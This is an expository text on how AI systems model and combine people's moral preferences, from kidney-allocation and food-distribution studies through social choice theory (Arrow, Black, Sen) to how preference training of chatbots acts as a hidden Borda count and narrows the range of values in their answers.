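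People's accounts of their reasons don't always match their behaviour. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature influenced them. The gap between these ratings and the fitted weights was largest among people with steady answers, who said they considered more features than they seemed to use. The difference between groups was only marginally significant, and it may be due to the model as much as to the people, because a feature that someone uses only to break ties would barely affect the fitted weights.

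### How people explain their choices

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about the same kind of decision. The participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. They said which features mattered, chose between the patients in three pairs, and gave their reasons as they went.

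A Bradley-Terry model with fixed weights assumes that every extra dependant adds the same amount, whatever else is true of the patient. Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise departed from this rule. Some asked only whether a patient had any dependants. One of them reasoned that losing a parent is so terrible for a child that it should not matter whether the patient has one child or two. Several people ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, because they had heard in the introduction that patients on dialysis live 5–10 years on average. Others counted dependants only if the children, or the patient, were young, so the weight of one feature depended on another.

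For example, suppose a participant adds 0.8 to a patient's score for having any dependants and 0.1 for each life year gained. Patient C has two dependants and would gain 10 years. Patient D has one dependant and would gain 12. Both get 0.8 for dependants, so D leads by 0.2 and the participant will probably choose D. A model that adds 0.8 for each dependant puts C ahead by 0.6 and predicts that the participant will choose C with a probability of 65%.

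Some participants decided without adding up the patients' features. One compared life years first and considered dependants only if the years were close. Others ignored small differences before comparing what was left, and a few gave each patient points. Yet when the interviewers described five strategies, including following one's gut, many participants said that assigning weights to features matched their own method best. They could say which weights were larger but not give exact values. Some seemed to describe the policy they would recommend instead of how they had just decided, so their answers offer only modest support for linear models.

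Two people can give a factor the same weight because of different values. Some participants counted years on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of suffering on dialysis, and some as a place in a queue that fairness requires everyone to respect. A model that had learned only the weight would treat these participants alike, even if a better form of dialysis removed most of the suffering. That change would give those concerned with suffering a reason to put less weight on waiting time, but not those concerned with fairness.

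During the interviews, four participants reversed their view of whether a feature was relevant, usually after thinking of a new reason. One had dismissed working hours but then used them as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". In a survey, the same change would have looked like inconsistency. Six participants were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their minds.

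Keswani and colleagues conclude that each person should have their own model, which should allow for thresholds and for features that interact, but they see no ready-made solution. If-then rules fit many of the explanations, but covering every case could take too many rules to manage. Neural networks can learn complicated patterns, but they don't process information as people do, and their reasoning is hard to inspect. Twenty interviews can show that such ways of thinking exist, but not how common they are or how often a simple formula would wrongly predict which patient someone would choose.

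### Choosing the next question

More complicated models need more answers, but people get tired of answering questions. Adaptive questioning, which computer scientists call active learning, is meant to get more information from each answer by using earlier answers to choose the next pair of patients. If Marta prefers A when B would gain 20 years but prefers B when B would gain 30, the most useful next question is one in which B would gain about 25. A random question might set B's gain at one year, and her answer would add almost no information.

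*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examined active learning's assumptions that preferences are stable, the model has the right form, and answers contain little noise. The study compared two adaptive methods with random questions on simulated people, who each answered up to 50 questions. When preferences were stable, the adaptive methods did better than random questions.

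The advantage often disappeared when a simulated person changed their weights partway through. With five features, the better method, a Bayesian one, usually recovered and overtook random questioning. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse. They had chosen their earlier questions to estimate weights that the person no longer held.

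A model of the wrong form had a similar effect. Adaptive questions brought at most a slight gain when simulated people used if-then rules with thresholds. The Bayesian method kept its lead when noise only changed choices between patients with similar scores, but mostly lost it when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next.

Real people seem to show both kinds of noise. They tend to change sides in close calls, which resembles the first kind, while the shifting weights of the 153 people in the least steady group look more like the second. Adaptive questioning favors close calls because they reveal the most about where a person's preference switches, but people answer them least consistently. Designers could repeat a few questions before deciding whether to use the method, although this would add back some of the questions it is meant to eliminate.

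### Whether a personal model is worth building

People gave the same answer to the easy pairs at least 99% of the time, which suggests that a person has some stable preferences for a system to encode, even if other answers change within days. But nearly everyone agreed on the easy pairs, so a system could get them right without knowing anything about the individual.

The contested pairs provide a better test. When people chose between a patient with a dependant and 10 years to gain and a patient with no dependants and 20 years to gain, a system that always predicted the group's choice would have been right 53% of the time. One that predicted each person's usual choice would have been right 86% of the time. Some of that advantage comes from hindsight, because the usual choice is known only after all the answers are in, but chance alone would have given the second system only about 60%. People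 can waver and still differ from one another consistently over two weeks, but none of these studies followed anyone for months.

People also differ in which choices they find easy. The interviewees split 14 to 6 over one pair of patients, but one interviewee decided quickly because every feature that mattered to them favoured the same patient. A personal model can show that such a choice is easy for that person, even when a model of the group would show disagreement.

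The objection is stronger for close calls. Boerstler and colleagues consider stability of 80–90% good enough for choosing between a candy bar and a piece of fruit, but not for deciding who gets a kidney, and they argue that policies on such matters shouldn't rest on surveys that ask each question once. If a system computes a 52% chance that Marta would choose A and prints only "A", a doctor will mistake a near tie for a conviction. The system could at least report the near tie and leave the decision to people, as most of the interviewees wanted. One participant instead hoped that following a computer's answer would spare him or her the guilt. But even if Marta is indifferent, the two patients still care about the outcome, and each could reasonably ask for more than a guess about which of them she would have chosen that day.

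## Distributing donated food: combining many people's trade-offs

Even with a perfect model of Marta, a hospital would not know what to do when Joel disagrees with her. Somebody has to combine their trade-offs into one decision. 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, let the people involved in its work try this with a decision it makes many times a day, where to send donated food.

The charity takes surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Employees called dispatchers choose which organisation gets each donation. A dispatcher may handle more than 100 donations on a busy day and often chooses recipients for convenience, so 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that the charity's community built to recommend recipients.

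The conflict was between equity and efficiency. Lee and colleagues define equity as giving food to recipients with greater need, and measure efficiency by how far the food travels. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so the nearest organisation may need the food less. When the food goes further, volunteers have to make longer trips and the charity has to work harder to recruit them.

### Who took part

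The 23 participants, counting a couple who worked together as one, were the three employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donor organisations. Everyone except the employees had answered an email from the charity. All but one were white. Fifteen finished every individual session over a year.

The people who eat the food did not take part, so staff of the recipient organisations represented them. The charity had no contact details for these clients, and Lee and colleagues reasoned that the clients knew too little about how the food arrives to judge the effects on everyone else. But someone who eats at a shelter could have a view on how much need should count against distance without knowing how the food gets there. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients later.

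### Two models of the same person

Participants judged possible recipients on eight factors: travel time, number of clients, the neighbourhood's access to fresh food, its income, its poverty rate, the time since the last donation, the number of recent donations, and the type of food. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have prompted biased guesses about the clients' race, gender or age.

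Each participant first answered 40–50 pairwise comparisons between invented recipients. Software then fitted a weight for each factor, using a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model. In a later session, participants wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points for each factor. Thirteen of them then answered another 50–100 comparisons, because their views had changed or they wanted a better model.

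Finally, the researchers showed each person both models without saying which was which, and tested the models on 50 new comparisons. Among the 14 people with complete figures, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of answers and the handwritten rules 78%. Accuracy varied widely between people, and for one volunteer the fitted model predicted only 56% of answers while the handwritten rule predicted 80%. Ten of the 15 people who chose between the models picked the fitted one.

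The method of expressing preferences also affected what people seemed to value. One of the charity's employees thought about daily operations during the comparisons, so her fitted model gave a lot of weight to travel time, while her handwritten rule favoured income and poverty. She chose the fitted model because it was closer to practice, although she liked the rule as a way to push herself beyond operational thinking. A shelter director chose his handwritten rule, even though it predicted only 76% of his answers and his fitted model predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case answers.

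### How the models voted

For each donation, the software uses every participant's model to rank all available recipients, then combines the rankings by Borda count. With *m* recipients, each ranking gives *m* − 1 points to the first, *m* − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. The recipient with the most points wins.

Suppose three people rank a pantry first, a shelter second and a church kitchen third, while two people rank the shelter first, the kitchen second and the pantry third. If a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none, the pantry gets 6 points, the shelter 7 and the kitchen 2. The shelter wins, although most people put the pantry first, because everyone ranks the shelter first or second. This method, called Borda count, tends to favour options that many people find acceptable, and in the charity's system the top twelve recommendations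 often included no group's first choice. Seven participants asked to see those first choices as well.

Participants also had to decide how much each vote should count, and all but one thought this should depend on a person's role. Lee and colleagues averaged their proposals and divided each group's votes equally among its members:

| Group | Share of votes | Participants | Votes each (out of 100) |
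|---|---|---|---|
| The charity's employees | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

Most participants gave employees the largest share of the votes because employees run the operation and know the whole system. Even the donors gave themselves the smallest share, or one tied for smallest, because they have no further part in the process once the food has left. Under these shares, one employee has as much influence as five recipient organisations. When the employee with two models chose the one that stressed travel time, she moved 15 votes out of 100.

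### What the algorithm changed

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had handled in 2018. The Gini index in the table is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation receives them all.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Donations to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
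| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better on both equity and efficiency, so the dispatchers can't have been trading one for the other. Lee and colleagues attribute the uneven distribution partly to memory, since dispatchers tended to pick organisations they had used recently. Any reasonable formula might have corrected that habit. The improvement can't be credited to the voting without comparing the vote with another method, such as a formula that uses the average of everyone's weights.

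The simulation also left out some of the constraints on a real dispatcher. It excluded organisations that were closed or didn't take that type of food, but it didn't test whether a volunteer would have accepted the trip. The Gini index treats an after-school programme with 20 clients and a pantry with 500 as equally deserving of a donation. Participants might not have accepted this, since they disagreed about whether larger or smaller organisations should come first.

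### How participants judged it

Participants generally considered the algorithm fair because so many kinds of people had helped to build it, and eight came to see the charity more favourably. Almost all participants also liked that a dispatcher makes the final choice from the twelve recommendations. They had volunteered for a long project and had come to know the researchers, and one donor said he trusted the algorithm because he trusted the people who made it.

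The participants also saw each other's models. All of them favoured poorer areas and areas with less access to fresh food, but the employees gave travel time and the date of the last donation much more weight than other factors. This disagreement came partly from a factual mistake. The employees had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the models showed that many did not. One employee wondered whether she had been listening mainly to the volunteers who complained.

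For one volunteer, seeing the models had the opposite effect. She cared most about poverty, income and access to food, and when she saw how little weight the employees gave these factors, she trusted the charity less, though she still called the algorithm fair.

Lee and colleagues consider it virtually impossible for participants to benefit from misreporting their priorities, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. That seems too optimistic about the recipient organisations. A pantry in a neighbourhood with a poverty rate of 53% would benefit from a heavy weight on poverty in almost every decision, whatever its director believed about equity. Lee and colleagues want the point tested in practice, and say they don't know how the method would work in a polarised community.

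### When majorities go in a circle

Three residents of the building with the lobby camera are enough to show what can go wrong.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Open | Staff only | No log |
| Teacher | Staff only | No log | Open |
| Student | No log | Open | Staff only |

The student would prefer no log, but if there must be one, he doesn't want the staff to know things about residents that the residents can't see for themselves.

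The accountant and the student prefer an open log to staff-only access. The accountant and the teacher prefer staff-only access to no log. The teacher and the student prefer no log to an open one. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, even though each resident's ranking is consistent. A Borda count doesn't produce a winner either, because each option gets 3 points.

If the committee votes on two options at a time, the order of the votes decides the result. If it first compares "open" with "staff only", "open" wins but then loses to "no log". If it first compares "staff only" with "no log", "staff only" wins but then loses to "open". Whoever writes the agenda can therefore choose the outcome, and so can a programmer who sets the order in which the software compares options.

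In *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making* (1948), the economist Duncan Black showed that such circles can't occur if the options can be arranged on a line so that everyone's preferences are single-peaked. This means that options get worse for each person the further they are from that person's favourite in either direction. Here the line runs from most to least disclosure: open, staff only, no log. The accountant and the teacher fit this pattern, but the student ranks both ends above the middle.

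If the nurse takes the student's place and ranks "no log" first, "staff only" second and "open" last, everyone's preferences are single-peaked and the circle disappears. Staff-only access now beats each of the other options two votes to one. With an odd number of voters, Black's result guarantees that the middle person's favourite, here the teacher's, beats every other option.

The student broke the pattern by adding a second value, equality between residents and staff. Preferences about privacy versus transparency can often be placed on one line, but the preferences of people who also care about equality, cost or safety may not fit on it. Black's result doesn't remove the disagreement either. The accountant and the nurse both still lose to an option that a majority prefers to either of theirs.

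### Arrow's theorem

Borda count always produces a ranking without circles, but it has another weakness. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, illustrate it with an example that can be applied to the charity. Half the voters rank five recipients in the order shelter, school club, clinic, pantry, kitchen. The other half rank them pantry, kitchen, shelter, school club, clinic. If one voter stands for each half, the points are:

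| | Shelter | Pantry | School club | Kitchen | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five open | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| School club and clinic closed | 2 | 3 | – | 1 | – |

The shelter ranks first when all five organisations are open. When the school club and the clinic close for the afternoon, the pantry ranks first instead, although nobody has changed their mind about the shelter or the pantry. The charity's algorithm could produce this reversal because it drops closed organisations before it ranks the rest.

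In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule has some weakness of this sort. Suppose that two or more people rank three or more options, and a rule must turn their rankings into a ranking for the group. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent group ranking whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
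- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

A simplified version of the argument assumes three voters and a rule that treats all voters and all options alike. If the rule compares options two at a time, it must treat every two-to-one split the same way. For the accountant, the teacher and the student, siding with the majority produces a circle, and siding with the minority produces the same circle in reverse. The rule must therefore treat every two-to-one split as a tie.

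Now consider three other residents. From best to worst, the first ranks the options "staff only", "no log", "open"; the second "staff only", "open", "no log"; and the third "no log", "staff only", "open". Two of the three prefer "staff only" to "no log", and two prefer "no log" to "open". Both comparisons are therefore ties, so the group must rank "staff only" and "open" equally. But all three residents prefer "staff only" to "open", so the rule breaks the second condition. Arrow's full proof doesn't need to assume equal treatment, only that nobody is a dictator.

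Majority voting fails the first condition and Borda count fails the third. Black's result avoids the problem by limiting which rankings people may hold. Another approach is to consider how strongly people feel, which rankings leave out. The bargaining agents did this for Ines, Rob and Yusuf by multiplying utilities, but that method rewards people who exaggerate. The participants' models in *WeBuildAI* also contain scores, but Borda count keeps only their order. This loses information about how strong preferences are, but it also stops people who answer more consistently from gaining influence through larger weights.

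### Personal rights against a shared preference

A designer might try to avoid some of these votes by letting people decide about their own data. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that such individual control can conflict with one of the weakest requirements for a group decision, that it should follow a preference everyone shares.

Suppose a firm will publish at most one salary as a trial of openness. It can publish Ana's, Ben's, or none. Ana, a manager, thinks pay should be private, but she would rather expose her own salary than that of Ben, a junior colleague. From best to worst, she ranks the options none, Ana's, Ben's. Ben thinks pay should be public and managers should go first, so he ranks them Ana's, Ben's, none.

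If Ana and Ben each decide about their own salary, "none" beats "Ana's" and "Ben's" beats "none", so the firm would publish Ben's salary. But both would rather publish Ana's than Ben's. Following that shared preference as well creates a cycle in which every option loses to another. Sen proved that no rule can handle every possible set of preferences while always following unanimous ones and letting at least two people each settle even one such personal choice.

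Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights don't belong in a ranking of outcomes. People exercise their rights first, and the group chooses among the outcomes that remain. Ana keeps her salary private, Ben publishes his, and the firm has nothing more to decide. This rule is easy to build into software, but both of them like the result less than an available alternative.

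Allan Gibbard and others argued that people may waive or trade their rights. Ana could agree to publish her salary if Ben keeps his private, and both would be better off by their own standards. The firm could easily enforce the agreement, but Sen objected that they might have good reason not to make it. Ana may think that Ben's salary is his own business and refuse to bargain over it, even though she would like him to keep it private.

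Sen's preferred reply is that not every preference should count. The shared preference for publishing Ana's salary depends on her wishes about Ben's pay and his wishes about hers. If the firm sets those wishes aside, nothing overrides the two personal decisions. An AI system could follow this advice only if it had data on what each preference was about. When Ana picks "Ana's" over "Ben's" in a pairwise comparison, her answer doesn't record whose privacy she had in mind.

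### Pooling opinions before the vote

Noothigattu and colleagues used a different method with a much larger group, visitors to the Moral Machine website. The site asked what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do, for example stay on course and kill its passengers or swerve and kill people crossing the street. The researchers used 18.25 million of these comparisons from 1.3 million people to design a system that would choose for the car when harm was unavoidable and the law did not determine the choice.

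The method learns a model of each voter, then combines the models into a single model of society before any decision arises. The combined model gives each option an average utility, with random variation around it. If option A has a higher average than option B, then any ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, as a result, the option with the highest average is a winner under every voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never makes an option lose because it rose in someone's ranking. Borda count and most other common rules meet these conditions, so the choice between them hardly matters.

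They also prove that Borda count is stable in such a model, so closing the school club could not hand the pantry's rival a defeat. These results are correct, but they depend on the assumption that disagreement looks like random variation around one common scale. The accountant, the teacher and the student would appear in the combined model as a public that finds the three options about equally good. The voting rule meets no circle because the pooling has already removed it. (Chatbot training also pools people's comparisons, in what amounts to a hidden vote.)

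Pooling has the practical advantage of speed. The charity's software took about five seconds to produce recommendations from 23 separate models, which is fast enough for a bread delivery but far too slow for a car whose brakes have failed.

One argument for combining opinions is that individual moral mistakes cancel out. Noothigattu and colleagues quote Conitzer and colleagues, who suggest that a combined system may be morally better than any one person. Combining opinions could correct occasional lapses, but it doesn't help when most people share a mistake or when two large groups sincerely disagree.

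*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to how the Moral Machine data were used. Edmond Awad, who helped run the Moral Machine, had called its purpose purely descriptive, yet he and two of his co-authors also worked on the proposal to automate decisions with its results. Noothigattu and colleagues are open about this change of purpose, but it still matters because people may answer differently when asked what they would prefer than when asked what every car should do.

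### Between the majority and the outlier

Instead of fixing one rule, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, let decision-makers adjust how far a shared value system protects the people furthest from it. If residents' weights on privacy are *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, a one-value version of the method looks for the shared weight *x* that minimises

|*x* − *w*₁|ᵖ + |*x* − *w*₂|ᵖ + … + |*x* − *w*ₙ|ᵖ

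When *p* is 1, the sum counts every unit of distance equally, which gives the utilitarian rule. As *p* rises, large distances count for more, until only the most distant person matters, which gives the egalitarian rule. Take the nine residents who give privacy a weight of 0.3 and the one who gives it 0.9, with the scores for the three arrangements from the earlier example:

| *p* | Shared weight | Open | Staff only | No log |
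|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | **6.90** | 5.60 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.36 | **6.48** | 5.72 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 5.85 | **5.90** | 4.50 |
| Infinity | 0.60 | 4.80 | **6.20** | 6.00 |

Changing *p* from 2 to 3 changes the decision, even though everyone's values stay the same. The method makes the choice between majority and minority visible, but someone still has to make that choice. A committee that disagrees about the camera will probably also disagree about *p*.

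Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the method on countries in the European Values Study, a large survey. They estimated how much weight each country gives to religiosity and to permissiveness, and how religious and non-religious people there judge divorce and adoption by same-sex couples. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) later applied it to data from 876 people in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The utilitarian setting left some participants very far from the shared value system. When combining people's views on which values matter for which policy, the egalitarian setting brought their results much closer together, but partly by making most of them worse off than they would be in smaller groups.

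### Keeping several value systems

If no single value system fits everyone, a designer can look for a few that each fit a group. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* tests this on 388 Swiss train travellers, who each chose between two routes nine times. The method explains their choices by three values: saving time, saving money and comfort. It groups travellers whose choices suggest that they weigh these values similarly.

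A single value system reproduced 80.7% of the average traveller's choices, and three value systems reproduced 84.5%. About 262 travellers put comfort first, 88 put time first and 38 put cost first. Business travellers were much more common than average in the group that put time first, and people on shopping trips were more common in the group that put cost first.

The gain of 3.8 percentage points is only about one extra correct choice for every three travellers. Some of it would appear even if the groups were meaningless, because the method puts each traveller in the group that best fits the same nine choices used to measure accuracy. When the researchers fitted one neural network to all the travellers without requiring it to respect the three values, it reproduced about 96% of choices. The network may have memorised some of them, but the travellers may also have differed less than the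 groups suggest, and three weights may describe their choices poorly.

The groups may also reflect circumstances more than values. Someone whose employer pays for the ticket has a reason to choose the fastest train, but might choose the cheapest one when paying for their own trip on a Saturday. A system that recorded this person as valuing time over money would be wrong about the Saturday trip.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues start from individuals and let groups form. For each person, the method records how much weight they give each value and how well they think each option serves it. It also records a tolerance, which is how far the person is willing to move on either. The software then repeats these steps:

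1. It links people whose positions are within each other's tolerance.
2. It moves each person's position towards those of the people they are linked to, while pulling it back towards their original position.
3. It cuts links between people who are no longer within tolerance and adds new ones.

Each remaining group has a shared value system. People resist change more on values they care about. For someone who gives safety a weight of 0.6, the penalty for moving it by 0.1 is (0.1/0.4)², or about 0.063. For someone who gives it 0.2, the penalty is (0.1/0.8)², or about 0.016, a quarter as much.

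Residents of Súdwest-Fryslân had rated six energy policies, and earlier research had estimated how they ranked five values, such as cost-effectiveness and self-determination. The method divided the 876 participants into 45, 8, 3 or 1 groups, depending on the tolerance. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the version with eight groups because it served people nearly as well as the one with 45 and was much easier to interpret. One of the eight groups gave its top ranking to becoming the sustainable energy provider for the whole country, and another ranked that policy last.

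In the European Values Study data, a moderate tolerance split the countries into two groups, one mostly Eastern European but including Italy and Portugal, and the other mostly Western European. A stricter tolerance gave eleven groups. But this test represents each country by one value system, so it can't detect differences between people in the same country, which account for most of the variation in values.

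In both tests, people's positions were closer to their group's value system than to a single shared one, as expected with smaller groups of similar people. The researchers gave everyone the same tolerance, which they set from the distances between participants. Participants had not said how far they were willing to move, although the method relies on that information to make an agreement acceptable.

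Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could offer different policies in different areas if each area has a large majority from one group. That would work for some local projects, but neighbours may belong to different groups. With the strictest tolerance, many of the Dutch groups had only one member. Such a person scores as fully satisfied because they agree perfectly with their group's value system, regardless of what the municipality builds near their home.

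## One chatbot for a divided country: what preference training keeps and loses

A municipality that sorts its residents into eight groups can look at eight value systems before it decides. Chatbot developers usually pool comparisons from many people without first looking at such differences, then train one model that answers everybody.

### From many comparisons to one score

An annotator reads a user's message and two possible answers, and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these picks to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. They fit the scores to the picks with the same Bradley-Terry formula as the kidney studies, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores.

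Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write high-scoring answers. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. This method, direct preference optimisation, uses the same formula.

The kidney researchers fitted separate weights for each person, and the food charity kept 23 models, but a standard reward model has no input identifying who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't given to the reward model. This can also include the day of the week or the instructions the annotator was following.

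Because every answer gets one number, all possible answers to a message form a single ranking. The reward model can represent disagreement only as a smaller gap between scores. Suppose annotators choose a blunt answer over a gentle one 60% of the time. The formula then scores the blunt answer about 0.41 higher. As with the pooled kidney choices, every annotator may be wavering between the two, or 60% may always prefer the blunt answer and 40% the gentle one. If users are split in the second way, a chatbot that is always blunt will give four in ten of them the kind of answer they don't want every time.

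### The vote inside the training

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, the rule the food charity used openly. They define an answer's count as the average share of picks it wins against the other answers, which gives the same order as adding up points. The proof assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, that there are unlimited comparisons, and that the model can give any answer any score.

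The answer that wins most often on average ends up with the highest score because of how training adjusts the scores. Training raises an answer's score when it wins more often in the data than the formula predicts, and lowers it when it wins less often. The scores settle when predicted and actual wins match, apart from a small correction that stops the scores from growing without limit.

To see how this can affect a minority, suppose a company's assistant answers questions about why a colleague is away. It can disclose the full reason, part of it or nothing. Of the users, 55% slightly prefer full disclosure and 45% strongly prefer none. Nobody makes a mistake when comparing answers.

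| | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 55% of users | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Utility for 45% of users | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.55 | 0.765 | **0.89** |
| Average share of picks won | **55%** | 50% | 45% |

Full disclosure wins 55% of picks against each of the other answers. Partial disclosure gets 45% against full and 55% against none, which averages 50%. The reward model therefore ranks full disclosure first and none last, the reverse of their order by average utility. Choosing full disclosure over none raises utility by 0.2 for each person in the majority and lowers it by 1 for each person in the minority, but a pick from either group counts the same.

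More comparisons wouldn't help. Suppose the 45% cared as little as everyone else, with utilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Everyone would still make the same picks, but full disclosure would now have the highest average utility, at 0.91, compared with 0.90 and 0.89 for the other two options. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities, even with unlimited data.

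Mistakes can help reveal how strong preferences are, because people with mild preferences may waver more. Suppose each user's picks follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with scores equal to five times their utilities. The majority would then pick full disclosure over none only 73% of the time, and the minority less than 1% of the time. "None" would win about 60% of these picks and come first in the count. Participants in the kidney studies did change sides more often in close calls, so real data probably contain some information about strength. But a person can also hold a mild preference consistently.

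Average utility isn't obviously the right standard either, because adding up utilities assumes that one person's 0.2 is comparable with another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the average seems right. Most customers of a college-admissions chatbot come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their choices train the chatbot to mention it less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. But the researchers also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

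In the office example, the Borda count agrees with the majority, but it doesn't always. The 2026 survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that Borda can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. When five people ranked recipients of donated food, the pantry beat every other recipient head-to-head but lost to the shelter under Borda.

Borda count also rewards some false answers. Among 100 users of the office assistant, full disclosure leads partial disclosure by 110 points to 100. If 11 of the 45 users who want no disclosure pretend to like partial disclosure best, it wins by 111 to 110, and they get an answer worth 0.6 to them instead of one worth 0. A paid annotator who will never use the chatbot has little reason to misreport their preferences, but an organised group that cares about one topic might do so.

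As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range suggests that annotators are divided by something the data doesn't record. They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The new model preferred it for 13% when it judged each answer by the bottom of its range. Its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell by only two percentage points.

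Judging answers by the bottom of the range is a cautious rule that protects whoever dislikes an answer most. That makes sense for instructions on building a weapon, but less so for an answer about abortion, where somebody will strongly dislike almost anything the chatbot could write. The chatbot also still gives everyone the same answer under this rule.

### What people chose in five countries

The more people disagree about the answers chatbots actually give, the more a single ranking loses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each.

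One of the four answers was a Llama model's default. The researchers had curated the other three to differ in values, with one balanced and two taking opposite sides. Most of the prompts concerned one of two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

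The traditional or survival answer scored 0, the balanced answer 0.5, and the secular-rational or self-expression answer 1. Each person's position was the average of their scores, excluding default answers. In all five countries, positions clustered around "balanced" but spread widely, with many people clearly in each of the four corners. The two dimensions explained little of the difference between countries on these prompts, which fits what the value surveys found about people in general.

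Some of the spread is due to chance. Each person saw about 14 prompts across the two dimensions, perhaps seven on each. If people picked at random among the three curated answers to seven prompts, about a quarter of them would average more than 0.2 from the middle. And an average of 0.5 can describe someone who always wants balance, or someone who wants a traditional answer about marriage and a secular one about medicine.

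Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o place the answers on the same dimensions. In English, nearly all the models scored high on both secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people matched the models, even under a generous test that counted a person as matched if they scored at least as high on each dimension as the model that scored lowest on it. The other 59% were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than all 21 models. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

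GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time, so individual placements contain errors. The study also includes no model released after February 2026. Even so, a company that let its users choose among these 21 models would have given them much less choice than they might expect from 21 models.

### Answers that nobody could pick

The narrow range of answers also affects training, because developers usually have language models write the answers that annotators compare. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about how healing takes time. If all the answers on offer are secular, a religious annotator can only pick the one she dislikes least. The reward model is then trained to treat her choice as a preference for that answer, with no information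 about the reply she wanted.

Developers typically produce the candidates by sampling the same model several times, with some randomness in the choice of words. On average across the models, a set of four answers included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Increasing the randomness didn't reliably help, because it changed the wording more than the values.

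The researchers' solution is to ask one model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model can then take account of the answers it has already written, so a secular first reply makes another secular reply less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%. If every prompt is equally likely to get a traditional answer, the 15% figure means that about one in 25 independently sampled answers is traditional. A developer would then need about 23 independent answers per prompt to reach 60%.

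To check that this matters for training, Zhang and colleagues simulated annotators with a language model that always picked whichever answer was closer to one chosen value, such as traditional values. They then tried to teach that preference to other models by four common methods. With independently sampled answers, even from 21 different models, training barely moved the models closer to the chosen value. With the deliberately varied answers from one model, training on the comparisons moved them closer in roughly 70–90% of cases. The same language model picked the answers and judged the results, so this test would not reveal its mistakes, but such mistakes can't easily explain why one set of candidates worked and the other didn't.

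Nearly half the varied sets still lacked a survival answer. What counts as "diverse values" depends on the model that writes the candidates. A resident who wants an answer the model didn't write is no better off than before, and the data won't record her preference.

### Two datasets of comparisons

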